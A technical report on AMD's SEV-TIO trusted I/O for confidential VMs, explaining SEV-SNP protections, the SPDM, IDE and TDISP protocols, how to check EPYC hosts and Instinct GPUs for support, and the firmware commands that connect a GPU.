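# AMD SEV-TIO and trusted device assignment for Instinct GPUs

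## What a confidential VM protects and why a GPU starts outside it

AMD's SEV-TIO lets a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) verify a PCIe device, such as a GPU, and then give that device access to the VM's encrypted memory. TIO stands for Trusted I/O, which AMD now uses as the feature's name. The hardware protects a confidential VM's memory and processor state from host software, meaning the hypervisor that runs the server's VMs and everything else the operator runs outside them. On AMD's EPYC server processors, SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) provides this protection.

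If a company loads a language model into an SEV-SNP VM on a rented cloud server, the cloud operator cannot read the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the users' prompts while they are in the VM's private memory. But the GPU does nearly all of the model's computing, and it needs the weights in its own memory before it can process a prompt. An ordinary GPU receives them by a route that the operator can read.

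### Memory keys, page ownership and attestation

The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) assumes a hostile, fully privileged hypervisor. It can read and write any physical memory, choose which physical page each of the VM's addresses maps to, and control the devices the VM uses. SEV-SNP leaves the hypervisor most of these powers but is designed to prevent it from using them to spy on the VM or tamper with it.

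The first protection is memory encryption. The AMD Secure Processor (ASP, which Linux code calls the PSP) is a small separate core on the processor chip with its own firmware. It generates a random key for each VM and loads it into the memory controller over a path that host software cannot reach. The controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so the plaintext exists only inside the processor package. Host software that reads the VM's memory gets ciphertext, and newer processors have an option called ciphertext hiding that prevents it from reading the ciphertext too.

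The VM, or "guest", chooses which memory to protect page by page. One bit in its page tables, the C-bit, marks a page as private (encrypted with the VM's key and reserved for the VM) or shared (readable and writable by host software). Most pages are private, but the guest keeps some shared to exchange data with the outside.

Encryption does not stop host software from overwriting a private page with junk, restoring an old copy of its ciphertext, or swapping one page for another. SEV-SNP guards against these attacks with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which has one entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. Each entry records the page's owner, the guest address where the page belongs, and a Validated bit. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) described the aim as ensuring that a VM reading a private page either sees the value it last wrote there or gets an exception.

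The Validated bit lets a guest detect when the hypervisor remaps a guest address to a different physical page, which the owner field alone does not. To add a page, the hypervisor first assigns it to the guest, an operation that always clears the bit. The guest then accepts the page with an instruction that sets the bit. If the hypervisor later remaps guest address A from physical page X to Y, it can write an RMP entry for Y and change its page tables, but the new entry's Validated bit is clear, so the guest's next access to A faults. Because the guest has already accepted A, the fault shows that the page has been moved, and the guest can stop. This works only if the guest never validates the same address twice. The same rule applies to a GPU's registers, because the guest also reaches them through memory addresses and must be sure that those addresses lead to the GPU.

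The guest also has four VM privilege levels (VMPLs), with 0 the highest. The RMP stores separate read, write and execute permissions for each level, so a small security service at level 0 can protect its memory from the guest's own operating system. A trusted device also gets a level. The IOMMU, which translates and checks the memory addresses a device uses, applies that level's permissions to the device's accesses.

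These protections help a customer only if the operator has turned them on, and the attestation report provides evidence of that. While the hypervisor loads the VM's initial memory, the ASP computes a hash of the pages' contents and layout, called the launch measurement. The guest can later request a report, which the ASP signs and which contains the launch measurement, the firmware versions, the VM's policy settings and 64 bytes chosen by the guest. A verifier can check that the report is fresh by giving the guest a random number to include in those 64 bytes. The guest can also use them for the hash of a public key, which ties the report to an encrypted connection.

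One of two keys signs the report. The ASP derives the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) from secrets in the individual chip and from the firmware versions, so old firmware cannot be passed off as new. AMD derives the other key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), from a seed that it keeps for each enrolled cloud provider, and the provider loads the key onto its machines. Asad and colleagues treat the two as equal proof of genuine AMD hardware, except that a VLEK certificate does not identify the chip. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes a flag that host software can set to replace the signature in VCEK reports with zeroes, which leaves them worthless as evidence to a verifier.

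None of the fields in the SEV-SNP report describes a GPU. Asad and colleagues note that the report has a flag for whether Trusted I/O is on, but that flag describes the host platform. The report can be valid even when the operator can read the GPU's memory, so evidence about the GPU has to come from the GPU itself.

### Why an assigned GPU sees only shared memory

Devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory themselves. Under SEV-SNP, the IOMMU looks up the RMP entry of every page a device tries to access. According to AMD's white paper on SEV-TIO (2023), the hardware treats each access by an ordinary device as if host software had made it.

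The rule is strict because host software normally programs the devices. Without the check, it could point a network card at a private page and have the card read or overwrite it. A second obstacle is that an ordinary device's accesses lack the identifier that travels with each of the guest's accesses, which the memory controller uses to pick the decryption key.

So a hypervisor can hand a whole GPU to a confidential VM without SEV-TIO, and the GPU may well work. It just cannot touch private memory. The guest gets data across through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that both sides can use. Take a 2 MB piece of a weights file:

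1. The guest reads the piece from its encrypted disk, decrypts it, and holds it in private pages.
2. The guest's kernel copies the 2 MB into the bounce buffer. Linux has a component for this, SWIOTLB, which works without changes to the application.
3. The driver writes the bounce buffer's address to the GPU's registers and starts the transfer. Host software can observe this register traffic too.
4. The GPU issues its DMA reads. The IOMMU finds pages that belong to the hypervisor and lets the reads through. Had the driver given the address of the private pages, the IOMMU would have blocked them.
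5. The data crosses the PCIe link and lands in the GPU's memory.

Results come back the same way, and the guest copies them from shared into private pages. The extra copy takes time, but exposing the data is a bigger problem. From step 2 on, host software can read the weights unless the guest has encrypted them first. It can also change them, because the RMP does not protect shared pages, so an operator could alter the model by replacing a few megabytes of weights without breaking into the VM.

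### A GPU has to see the plaintext

A guest can protect the data it sends to disks and network cards by encrypting it in software before copying it out. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes guests doing this before SEV-TIO. The disk stores only ciphertext, and the network card forwards packets already encrypted between the guest and a remote server. Neither device needs a key, so the guest doesn't have to trust either one.

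A GPU cannot multiply encrypted matrices at a practical speed, so it has to hold the plaintext. AMD gives this as the reason GPUs and machine-learning accelerators are the harder case, since the device itself must take part in the protocol. The GPU needs a key, but before it receives one, the guest needs grounds to believe that it is communicating with a real GPU running sound firmware, and not with an operator's program imitating one.

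Protecting data on its way to the GPU is also not enough, because the weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the process runs, together with prompts and intermediate results. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing clusters, notes that without a confidential mode on the GPU, its memory is the one place where plaintext has no hardware protection. The design relies on NVIDIA's mode, in which traffic still goes through bounce buffers but is encrypted, and the GPU shields its memory from the host and produces its own attestation. A GPU that uses bounce buffers can therefore still be protected, as long as it can decrypt the traffic, prove what it is, and keep the operator out of its memory.

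### SPDM, IDE and TDISP

AMD builds on public standards so that the same host mechanism works with any device that follows them. The standards divide the trusted work between a TEE security manager (TSM) on the host and a device security manager (DSM) in the device. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for a protected area such as a confidential VM. On AMD machines, the SEV firmware on the ASP acts as the TSM. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's GPU protection, describes the same pair for Intel's counterpart to SEV-TIO.

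SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, settles who the device is. It comes from the standards body DMTF. The device presents a chain of certificates that leads from its own identity key up to a certificate authority, typically the manufacturer's, and it reports measurements such as hashes of the firmware it has loaded. The two security managers then agree on keys and continue in an encrypted session. Host software carries the messages back and forth, but after that point it can only deliver them or fail to. (The white paper calls the ASP an SPDM "responder". In AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) the SEV firmware sends the requests and the device responds, and that is the version to build on.)

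Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) is a PCIe feature that encrypts and authenticates traffic between the processor's PCIe port and the device. Only those two ends hold the keys, which the security managers set up over their SPDM session. Any PCIe switch between them carries ciphertext, and the ends detect any change to it. IDE also stops another device on the bus from posing as the GPU.

Even when the GPU is genuine and its link is private, the operator's driver still configures it and could change a setting just after the guest has finished checking. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), published by PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, is designed to prevent this by locking the configuration. It locks a TEE device interface (TDI), the part of a device assigned to one VM. A TDI may be a whole device function or one of the virtual functions a device provides under SR-IOV,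 the PCIe feature for sharing a device among VMs. Once the TDI is locked, a change to a security-relevant setting either fails or puts the TDI into an error state, so the guest can inspect a configuration that stays fixed. TDISP also requires the device to isolate the guest's data from the operator's driver and to erase that data before returning the interface to unlocked use.

Some patches on the Linux mailing lists misname the protocol. In the patch that adds SEV-TIO link encryption to the kernel, Kardashevskiy (2025) expands TDISP as "Trust Domain In-Socket Protocol" but is referring to the same protocol.

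SEV-TIO ties these pieces to SEV-SNP. Even after the device is authenticated, the link encrypted and the TDI locked, the IOMMU blocks the TDI's accesses to private memory until the guest asks the ASP to allow them. Software that the customer controls therefore decides whether to allow access, but a guest that never examines the device's evidence can give a bad device access.

The white paper presents its contents as design goals that products may not meet. The firmware specification, at revision 0.91, is still labeled a technical preview and warns of changes that break compatibility. In October 2026, *CVM-Store* (2026), a paper on storage for confidential VMs, described TDISP as still not widely available in commercial products.

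### What the design defends against

The main adversary is host software. AMD treats the BIOS, the hypervisor, its drivers, other VMs and all PCI devices as fully untrusted, and assumes they may work together. SEV-TIO moves one device at a time out of that group at the guest's request, and the rest remain untrusted.

SEV-TIO adds a second adversary to the threat model, an attacker on the PCIe fabric. This could be a tampered switch, a malicious card in the next slot, or a technician with a probe on the link. IDE covers these attacks, but a probe on the memory bus of a running machine remains outside the threat model. Asad and colleagues cite TEE.Fail and Battering RAM as practical demonstrations of memory-bus attacks on current designs, and they conclude that the customer still trusts whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. In a public cloud, that is usually the same company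 that runs the hypervisor, which the customer has decided not to trust.

Denial of service is out of scope. The operator can refuse to run the VM or take the GPU away at any moment without the guest's consent. SEV-SNP also does not promise to stop every side-channel attack, in which host software infers information about the guest from timing or memory access patterns.

The trusted parts can also have faults. SEV-SNP relies on AMD's chip, the ASP firmware and the guest's own software. Researchers have extracted the secret behind the VCEK from first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which is enough to forge reports from those chips. SEV-TIO adds the GPU and its firmware to the trusted parts, and a GPU is far more complicated than a network card. The device's measurements identify its firmware, so a guest can reject a version with a known vulnerability, but they cannot show that the firmware is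 free of faults. If the GPU's firmware has a bug that exposes one customer's memory to the operator's driver, every check described above will pass and the weights will still leak.

### The Instinct line

Instinct is AMD's family of data-centre GPUs. AMD's page on confidential AI says that protection must extend from the processor to the accelerators, with TDISP as the shared protocol, but it doesn't mention any specific Instinct model. For this report, the models differ mainly in how they connect to the processor.

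The MI300X and its larger-memory successor, the MI325X, are modules that usually sit eight to a board. Each GPU has a PCIe link to the host and connects to the other GPUs over Infinity Fabric, AMD's interconnect. The MI350X and the higher-powered MI355X are the next generation and use the same arrangement. The MI350P is a card for a PCIe slot, and it is the simplest match for the design above because a single card does not have to share a model with other GPUs over other links.

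Some Instinct products do not use PCIe between the processor and the GPU. The MI300A is an APU, with processor cores and GPU in one package sharing one pool of memory, so there is no PCIe link between them for IDE to encrypt and no separate GPU memory to copy weights into. In the MI400 series, which includes the MI455X for large AI racks and the MI430X, which AMD aims more at scientific computing, the link from host to GPU is Infinity Fabric. IDE and TDISP are PCIe standards, and neither by itself protects traffic over other links.

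## Checking that the processor and the GPU support trusted I/O

SEV-TIO needs support from both the host and the GPU. The host needs a recent EPYC processor, a BIOS with the feature switched on, and SEV firmware that implements it. The GPU must implement SPDM, IDE and TDISP. An administrator can check the host quickly from the processor's model number and two feature bits. Checking the GPU is harder and requires reading its registers, because the AMD data sheets and firmware notes described below list several security features for the PCIe-connected Instinct models but none of those three protocols.

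### Which EPYC processors have it

AMD's SEV page lists the features added in each EPYC generation, and trusted I/O first appears under the 9005 series (Turin). SEV-SNP came earlier, with the 7003 series. The 9004 series (Genoa) added stronger memory encryption and room for more keys, but AMD does not list trusted I/O for it. It also does not list trusted I/O for the 8005 series, although that row includes other recent additions such as ciphertext hiding.

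An EPYC 7003 or 9004 server can run an SEV-SNP VM and produce a valid attestation report but cannot give a GPU access to the VM's private memory, so a working confidential VM is not evidence of SEV-TIO support. The model number is a better guide because its last digit gives the generation. AMD's firmware downloads use "9xx4" for Genoa and "9xx5" for Turin.

For the 9006 series, AMD lists these additions:

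- optimizations to the Reverse Map Table
- a stronger root of trust for the ASP, with Caliptra, an open-source design for the block that checks a chip's first firmware
- support for LMS, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers
- mitigations for physical and side-channel attacks

Each row of AMD's table lists only new features, so the 9006 presumably keeps Trusted I/O. None of the 9006's new features is specific to devices, and a 9005 host is enough for SEV-TIO. The physical mitigations could matter to a customer worried about probes on the memory bus, but the table does not specify which attacks they cover.

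### Which servers hold the GPUs

StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI350P* explains that the baseboards for MI300X, MI325X and MI350X modules need a purpose-built chassis. Buyers of these servers usually get the processor the manufacturer designed the system around, and for the MI300X that processor often lacked Trusted I/O. In the footnotes to an article on the MI350 series, AMD (2025) describes two of its own MI300X test machines, a Supermicro AS-8125GS-TNMR2 with an EPYC 9534 and another machine with an EPYC 9454. Both processors belong to the 9004 series. The footnotes do not list the host processor of the MI355X systems.

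Servers with Intel processors also cannot use SEV-TIO, whichever GPU they hold, because SEV, including SEV-SNP, exists only on AMD processors. Intel has its own counterpart to SEV-TIO, and a GPU that follows TDISP could in principle work with either.

AMD designed the MI350 series to fit platforms built for the MI300 series, reusing the chassis, power supply and cooling, so a provider could upgrade an older machine to MI355X modules and keep its 9004 processors. Someone judging an offer of "confidential MI355X" should ask for the exact models of both the processor and the GPU.

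Buyers of the MI350P choose their own host server. The MI350P is a dual-slot card for ordinary air-cooled servers, and up to eight fit in one machine, according to AMD's brochure. StorageReview calls it the first current-generation Instinct chip in nearly four years that fits a normal server. AMD markets it for infrastructure that customers already own, much of which has processors older than the 9005. The card may run well in those servers, but they can't support SEV-TIO.

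EPYC 9005 (Turin) processors already host other confidential accelerators. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, from November 2026, describes Turin hosts for the TPU 8tx, the first confidential AI chip that Google designed itself. This is consistent with AMD's table but does not by itself show that Google uses SEV-TIO to connect the chip.

### Detecting SEV-TIO on the host

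On a Linux host, the checks go in this order:

1. **Processor.** Confirm that the model is an EPYC 9005 or later.
2. **BIOS.** Turn on SEV-SNP, the IOMMU and the separate switch for SEV-TIO, which a server maker may list under another name. The BIOS reports the SEV-TIO switch in bit 1 of the IOMMU's Extended Feature 2 register (EFR2), according to Kardashevskiy (2025), in *iommu/amd*, the kernel patch that reads it. Recent kernels print the IOMMU's two extended-feature registers in the boot log as a pair of hexadecimal numbers, with EFR2 second. Bit 1 is set if that number ends in 2, 3, 6, 7, a, b, e or f.
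3. **SEV firmware.** The host sends the ASP a command called FEATURE_INFO and reads bit 1 of the value that AMD's firmware specification names Fn80000024_EBX_x00. The name looks like one of the processor's CPUID feature registers, but the value comes from the firmware.
4. **Initialization.** The host starts SEV-SNP with the command SNP_INIT_EX and sets its TIO_EN flag to 1. Linux does this only if both the BIOS and the firmware advertise support, as Kardashevskiy, in *crypto*, a companion patch, describes.

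Both feature tests check a "bit 1", but in different places, and each failure has a different remedy. On an EPYC 9005 machine, a clear bit in EFR2 points to a BIOS problem, where either the switch is off or the BIOS is too old to have one. If the EFR2 bit is set but the firmware's bit is clear, the machine needs newer SEV firmware. Very old firmware can fail earlier because it may lack the FEATURE_INFO command. The host can check whether that command is available with SNP_PLATFORM_STATUS.

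The firmware version is a poor substitute for the bit because processors with and without Trusted I/O share version 1.58. As of August 2026, AMD's SEV page offered 1.58.06 for the 9005 series, which supports Trusted I/O, and 1.58.02 for the 7003 and 9004 series, which do not. The page does not list the first version that supports the feature. AMD writes these versions in both decimal and hexadecimal, so a tool may show 1.58.06 as 1.3A.06.

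TIO_EN decides whether a VM can ever own a device's registers. The processor accesses those registers, and any memory the device exposes, through ordinary memory addresses, which is called memory-mapped I/O (MMIO). If TIO_EN is 0, SNP_INIT_EX permanently marks all MMIO pages in the Reverse Map Table as the hypervisor's, so host software cannot assign them to a confidential VM. If the flag is 1, the pages stay assignable and the command also initializes SEV-TIO in the IOMMUs. A later SNP_INIT_EX cannot change the flag unless it also rebuilds the table, so an operator should set the flag before starting any confidential VMs.

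A misconfigured kernel can also hide the feature. According to a fix to the Linux kernel's *iommu/amd* code, the detection code depends on the build option CONFIG_KVM_AMD_SEV. A kernel built without that option uses a dummy function instead of the real check, so the result doesn't show whether the hardware supports the feature.

All of these tests are for the operator. The hypervisor controls what hardware a customer sees inside a rented VM, and it can present anything. The customer's evidence about the host is the Trusted I/O flag in the signed SEV-SNP attestation report.

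### What the GPU must show

Every PCIe device has a configuration space, a standard set of registers that describe the device. The host reads them at startup. A GPU that supports SEV-TIO should show three things in these registers.

The first is a Data Object Exchange (DOE) mailbox, a small group of registers through which the host and the device pass messages, including the SEV firmware's SPDM messages. A mailbox alone does not confirm SPDM support, because other protocols use DOE too. The device must also list both plain and encrypted SPDM among the message types it accepts.

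The next item to check is the IDE capability, which describes the link encryption the device offers. An IDE link stream protects one hop between neighbouring ports, while a selective stream runs from the processor's root port to the device and stays encrypted through any switch on the way. AMD's firmware sets up selective streams, so the device must support them. The root port above the GPU also needs the IDE capability.

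The last of the three is the TEE-I/O bit in the Device Capabilities register, which shows that the device supports TDISP. This bit is the most specific, because a device can use SPDM only to identify itself, or IDE only to protect its traffic, without being able to lock its configuration for a VM.

An administrator can read all three on the host with the standard tool lspci. When run as root with `-vvv` and the GPU's address, lspci prints the device's capabilities, including the Device Capabilities register on the lines marked DevCap. Older versions don't decode the newer entries, so they may show DOE and IDE only by their numbers, 0x2e and 0x30, and omit the TEE-I/O bit. It is therefore worth updating lspci before concluding that a feature is missing.

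If the entries really are missing, the GPU does not offer SEV-TIO with its current firmware. The chip may still support it, because device firmware can hide a capability until the manufacturer is ready to support it. Recording the lspci output together with the GPU's firmware version lets someone repeat the test after an update.

The entries, if present, are only the device's own declaration. To test the support, the host uses the command TIO_DEV_CONNECT to ask the SEV firmware to connect to the GPU. The firmware then opens the SPDM session, sets up the encrypted streams and checks the device's TDISP capabilities. On Linux, an administrator starts this by writing to `tsm/connect` in the device's directory. Kardashevskiy's instructions with the kernel patches in *PCI/TSM* tell testers to look afterwards for the word "secure" in the stream state that lspci shows for both the root port and the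 device.

A customer cannot trust the result of an lspci check run inside the VM, because host software emulates the configuration space that the guest sees. The operator can run the check on the host and send the output, which is useful when choosing a machine, but the customer has to trust the operator to report it accurately.

### What AMD documents for each GPU

AMD makes its most direct claim for the MI350P. In a May 2026 flyer listing reasons to buy the card, AMD (2026) tells customers to combine it with EPYC 9005 processors "to embrace Confidential AI using AMD SEV". The flyer also lists secure boot, secure update and recovery, and "Platform-Level DICE Identity and Attestation", but does not mention SPDM, IDE or TDISP.

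The choice of processor suggests Trusted I/O, since the 9005 is the first generation to support it. But the flyer's claim could be true without Trusted I/O, because an SEV-SNP VM can also use an ordinary GPU through a bounce buffer, which leaves the model weights exposed. According to the flyer's small print, some AMD technologies may need third-party enablement or activation. The claim is a good reason to ask AMD which protocols the card implements, but it is too vague to base a deployment on.

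AMD's flyer states that the MI350P helps "encrypt GPU communication", but this does not establish that the card supports IDE on the PCIe link, because the flyer names no link or protocol. Nor does AMD's product page for the whole MI350 series, which has almost the same sentence. For the module versions, the phrase may refer to the Infinity Fabric links between GPUs, which have security features according to the modules' data sheets. The MI350P brochure lists PCIe as the card's only interconnect, so for that card the phrase either refers to PCIe or was copied from the series page.

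The latter is somewhat plausible, because the same sentence includes a promise of secure GPU sharing among tenants, while AMD's brochure for the card, also from May 2026, lists SR-IOV only as "future" support for up to four partitions. AMD's download page for the card (AMD, 2026), which carries a firmware tool dated 27 August 2026, lists "Yes" for SR-IOV. AMD (2026) describes the August release as the card's launch firmware. Either AMD added support over the summer or the page describes the hardware and not the released software. Until a buyer has confirmed SR-IOV on a card, the safe plan is to give each VM a whole MI350P.

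For the MI350X and MI355X, the main documents are two data sheets from May 2025. AMD's sheet for the MI350X and AMD's for the MI355X have the same security text and list the same host link, PCIe Gen 5 with 16 lanes. The text covers these features:

- **Secure boot, update and recovery.** These help ensure that the GPU runs only firmware AMD trusts. They protect the GPU from tampered firmware, but they do not give a guest any evidence of which firmware is running.
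- **DICE identity and attestation.** DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a standard way for a chip to derive its identity keys from a built-in secret and from measurements of its firmware. A device can use such keys to answer SPDM requests, so this is a piece that SEV-TIO could build on. AMD's sheets do not identify the protocol that a verifier would use, or whether a VM can request the evidence itself.
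- **SR-IOV.** The GPU can present up to eight partitions to different VMs and keep the tenants apart. TDISP requires more, because it must also keep the guest's data from the operator's own driver.
- **Infinity Fabric Link security.** This helps protect traffic between GPUs, which does not pass through the PCIe link to the host.

Neither sheet mentions encryption of the GPU's memory. Both list full-chip ECC, which corrects memory errors but does not keep data secret. The GPUs could still support trusted I/O without memory encryption, since a device can isolate the guest's data with access controls.

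The absence of TDISP from these sheets suggests that the feature was not ready for sale in May 2025, because AMD would have mentioned a feature that customers could use in a paragraph advertising security. The omission does not show what the silicon can do. AMD had little reason to advertise the GPU's part of the mechanism while the host's part was unfinished. It did not publish revision 0.91 of its SEV-TIO firmware interface until July 2025, and Kardashevskiy was still revising the Linux patches that detect and enable SEV-TIO that December.

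The firmware release notes are weaker evidence because they record changes in a release rather than all features. In the May 2026 notes for the MI350X and MI355X, AMD (2026) lists a root-of-trust component, along with fields for a security version and a signing key, and reports no enhancements. In the October 2025 notes for the MI350X, AMD (2025) describes a fix for false self-test errors in the root of trust. These entries support the secure-boot claims in the data sheets, but neither set of notes mentions SPDM, IDE or TDISP.

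There is less documentation for the older modules, the MI300X and MI325X. The May 2026 firmware notes for the MI300X list a root of trust in the firmware bundle (AMD, 2026). This component dates back to at least July 2024, when AMD (2024) added an alert for its non-fatal errors. The October 2025 notes for the MI325X also list a root of trust, and they mention a fix for a test tool that misbehaved "in SRIOV mode", which shows that the GPU runs with SR-IOV enabled (AMD, 2025). Neither set of notes mentions the three protocols. Trusted I/O is therefore undocumented in the firmware notes for both GPUs, but this does not show that it is unsupported.

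Anyone who needs a firm answer can ask AMD or the server maker to confirm in writing that the exact GPU model supports TDISP as an SEV-TIO device, and from which firmware version. A statement that the GPU "supports confidential computing" is not enough, because it could also describe a GPU that transfers data through a bounce buffer. Running lspci on a sample machine will show whether the hardware matches the written answer.

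The table shows the documented status of trusted I/O support for each GPU with a PCIe host link. None of the listed documents mentions SPDM, IDE, TDISP or encryption of GPU memory. The table omits the MI300A and the MI400 series because they connect to the processor in other ways.

| Product | Host link | Documented security features | Document and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | PCIe | Root of trust in the firmware bundle | AMD, firmware notes, May 2026 |
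| MI325X | PCIe | Root of trust in the firmware bundle; SR-IOV mode | AMD, firmware notes, October 2025 |
| MI350X | PCIe Gen 5 x16 | Secure boot, update and recovery; DICE identity and attestation; SR-IOV; Infinity Fabric Link security | AMD, data sheet, May 2025 |
| MI355X | PCIe Gen 5 x16 | Same as the MI350X | AMD, data sheet, May 2025 |
| MI350P | PCIe Gen 5 x16 | Secure boot, update and recovery; DICE identity and attestation; "Confidential AI using AMD SEV" with EPYC 9005 | AMD, flyer, May 2026 |
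| MI350P | PCIe Gen 5 x16 | SR-IOV as "future" support | AMD, brochure, May 2026 |
| MI350P | PCIe Gen 5 x16 | SR-IOV "Yes" | AMD, download page, August 2026 |

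## Connecting the GPU: authentication and PCIe link encryption

Once the host and the GPU both show support for trusted I/O, host software connects the GPU to the SEV firmware. It does this once per device, usually soon after the server starts, and no confidential VM needs to be running. Afterwards the ASP and the GPU share an encrypted session for control messages, and encrypted streams protect the PCIe traffic between them. The GPU still cannot reach any VM's private memory, and nobody has yet checked that it is a genuine AMD product.

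AMD defines the commands in its preview firmware specification, so names and codes may change. On Linux, the kernel driver issues them when the administrator writes to `tsm/connect`.

### Four commands

SNP_INIT_EX starts SEV-SNP for the whole machine and, with its TIO_EN flag set to 1, prepares the hardware for trusted I/O.

TIO_INIT takes no settings. It enables SEV-TIO in the IOMMUs and in the PCIe root ports, the processor's ends of its PCIe links. AMD is inconsistent about which command handles the IOMMUs, naming SNP_INIT_EX in the overview chapter and TIO_INIT in the command reference, but host software has to issue both anyway. SEV-TIO then stays on until host software shuts SEV-SNP down with the IOMMU_SHUTDOWN flag, which also disables SEV-SNP in the IOMMUs.

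TIO_DEV_CREATE creates the device context, which is the firmware's record of one device. Host software provides the memory pages for it and identifies the GPU by its PCIe address and root port. The firmware then changes the state of those pages in the Reverse Map Table so that host software can no longer modify them. The command sends nothing to the GPU, so it doesn't check anything about the GPU and would succeed even for a card with no security features.

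TIO_DEV_CONNECT opens the SPDM session and the IDE streams, so it is the first command that tests the GPU. Host software chooses the GPU certificate slot, the traffic classes to encrypt, and an ID for each stream.

If the GPU lacks a capability required for SPDM, IDE or TDISP, the firmware returns INVALID_CONFIG. The same code covers all three protocols, so the operator has to go back to the capability registers in lspci to find out which is missing. A GPU with no DOE mailbox does not reach this point, because host software has nowhere to write the first message.

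A failed connection leaves the device context unchanged, so the operator can, for example, update the GPU's firmware and try again. The table lists the refusals an operator is most likely to see.

| Command | Status code | Meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNP_INIT_EX | RMP_INIT_REQUIRED | TIO_EN differs from its value when the Reverse Map Table was built | Rebuild the table with the new value |
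| TIO_INIT | INVALID_PLATFORM_STATE | SNP_INIT_EX ran without TIO_EN | Repeat SNP_INIT_EX with the flag, rebuilding the table |
| TIO_DEV_CREATE | NOT_ENABLED | Trusted I/O is off or TIO_INIT has not run | Go back to the earlier commands |
| TIO_DEV_CREATE | INCORRECT_BUFFER_LENGTH | The donated memory is too small | Use the size that TIO_STATUS reports |
| TIO_DEV_CONNECT | INVALID_PLATFORM_STATE | Trusted I/O is off or TIO_INIT has not run | Go back to the earlier commands |
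| TIO_DEV_CONNECT | INVALID_PARAM | A setting is wrong, for example traffic class 0 is missing | Correct the settings |
| TIO_DEV_CONNECT | INVALID_CONFIG | The GPU lacks sufficient SPDM, IDE or TDISP support | Check lspci, then the GPU's firmware |
| TIO_DEV_CONNECT | SPDM_ERROR | The message exchange with the GPU failed | Retry, then suspect the GPU or the driver |

TIO_STATUS is a useful first check because it works even before SEV-SNP starts. It reports whether TIO_EN is on, whether TIO_INIT has run, and what buffer sizes the firmware requires.

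### How host software carries the messages

The ASP does not write to the GPU's mailbox itself. The mailbox is part of the PCIe configuration space of the GPU's function 0, which host software controls. In its white paper, AMD solves this by having host software transport every SPDM message between the two:

1. Host software issues TIO_DEV_CONNECT and supplies four buffers, for requests, responses, output and the firmware's own working notes.
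2. The SEV firmware writes an SPDM request into the request buffer and returns the status code SPDM_REQUEST.
3. Host software copies the request into the GPU's mailbox, waits for the answer and places it in the response buffer.
4. Host software issues the same command again. The firmware processes the answer, and if it needs to send another message, the loop returns to step 2.
5. When the firmware returns any other code, the loop stops. SUCCESS means that the GPU is connected, and the output buffer then holds the GPU's certificate chain. A request for a larger buffer means that host software must enlarge it and continue.

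Host software only needs to understand the label on each request, which marks it as plain or secured for the mailbox protocol. It passes the rest along without interpreting it. The scratch buffer holds the state of an unfinished handshake, so the firmware gives its pages their own state in the Reverse Map Table to protect them from host software. Each device can have only one exchange in progress, but exchanges with different devices can overlap.

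The host software that carries messages between the two sides may be hostile. The opening messages are unencrypted. In them, the two sides compare SPDM versions and agree on algorithms, and the GPU sends its certificates. Host software can read all of this and could change it. The two sides then perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each sends a fresh public value and combines the other's value with its own secret. Host software sees both public values but cannot compute the shared secret from them.

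The GPU then signs a digest of all the messages exchanged so far, including the unencrypted ones. If host software had removed the stronger algorithms from the list, for example, the digest computed by the ASP would differ from the one the GPU signed, and the handshake would fail. After the handshake, both sides encrypt and authenticate every message and count messages in each direction, so a message that has been altered or replayed fails its check.

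Host software can therefore only observe the length and timing of the messages or stop carrying them. Stopping them prevents the GPU from connecting, but SEV-TIO does not guarantee protection against denial of service.

The firmware accepts these algorithms for the session:

- Signatures: RSA-SSA 3072, ECDSA P-256 and ECDSA P-384
- Hashes: SHA-256 and SHA-384
- Key exchange: ECDH P-256 and ECDH P-384
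- Encryption with authentication: AES-128-GCM and AES-256-GCM

A device must support at least one entry on each line. TIO_DEV_STATUS, a command that reads the firmware's record of a device, shows which entries the two sides chose. None of the signature or key-exchange methods would withstand a large quantum computer. Someone who recorded the handshake and the encrypted link traffic today could in principle decrypt both later with one, which might matter to a customer whose model weights will stay valuable for many years.

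### The firmware does not check who made the GPU

The last certificate in the GPU's chain, the "leaf", holds the device's public key. AMD writes that the SEV firmware does not validate the chain and uses the leaf key "as if it is trustworthy". Each guest has to obtain the chain and decide whether to trust the device.

A successful TIO_DEV_CONNECT therefore proves only that the responder holds the private key for the certificate it presented. Host software carries the messages, so it could answer them itself with a certificate it had made, and the firmware would complete the handshake. The host software would then hold the session keys. The session prevents host software from reading or forging messages only if the responder's key belongs to a real GPU, which the firmware does not verify.

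This division of work is reasonable because any manufacturer can follow the I/O standards. To validate certificate chains itself, the firmware would need root certificates for every maker of trusted devices and a policy that suited every customer. Instead, it stores a SHA-384 digest of the chain in the device context, and the guest later uses the digest to confirm that it has received the same chain.

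The word "secure" beside a stream in lspci is evidence that link encryption is on, but not that the device is an Instinct GPU. An operator has to verify the GPU's identity separately.

### Encrypted streams on the PCIe link

Every PCIe packet carries a traffic class from 0 to 7, a label that ports can use to prioritize traffic. TIO_DEV_CONNECT creates one selective IDE stream for each class that host software selects, so a GPU can have up to eight. Class 0 is required, and many devices use only that class. Slides from Future Memory and Storage (2025), an industry conference, describe the same arrangement, in which a stream ID links packets to their stream.

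The ASP sends the stream keys to the GPU and the root port by separate routes. The GPU receives its copy inside the SPDM session, where host software carries only ciphertext. The root port receives its copy over an internal channel, which *SEV TIO* (Kardashevskiy, 2024), a set of conference slides, shows as separate from the paths that the host uses. The link is encrypted with AES-GCM, according to *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. AES-GCM encrypts the data and adds a tag that reveals any change to it.

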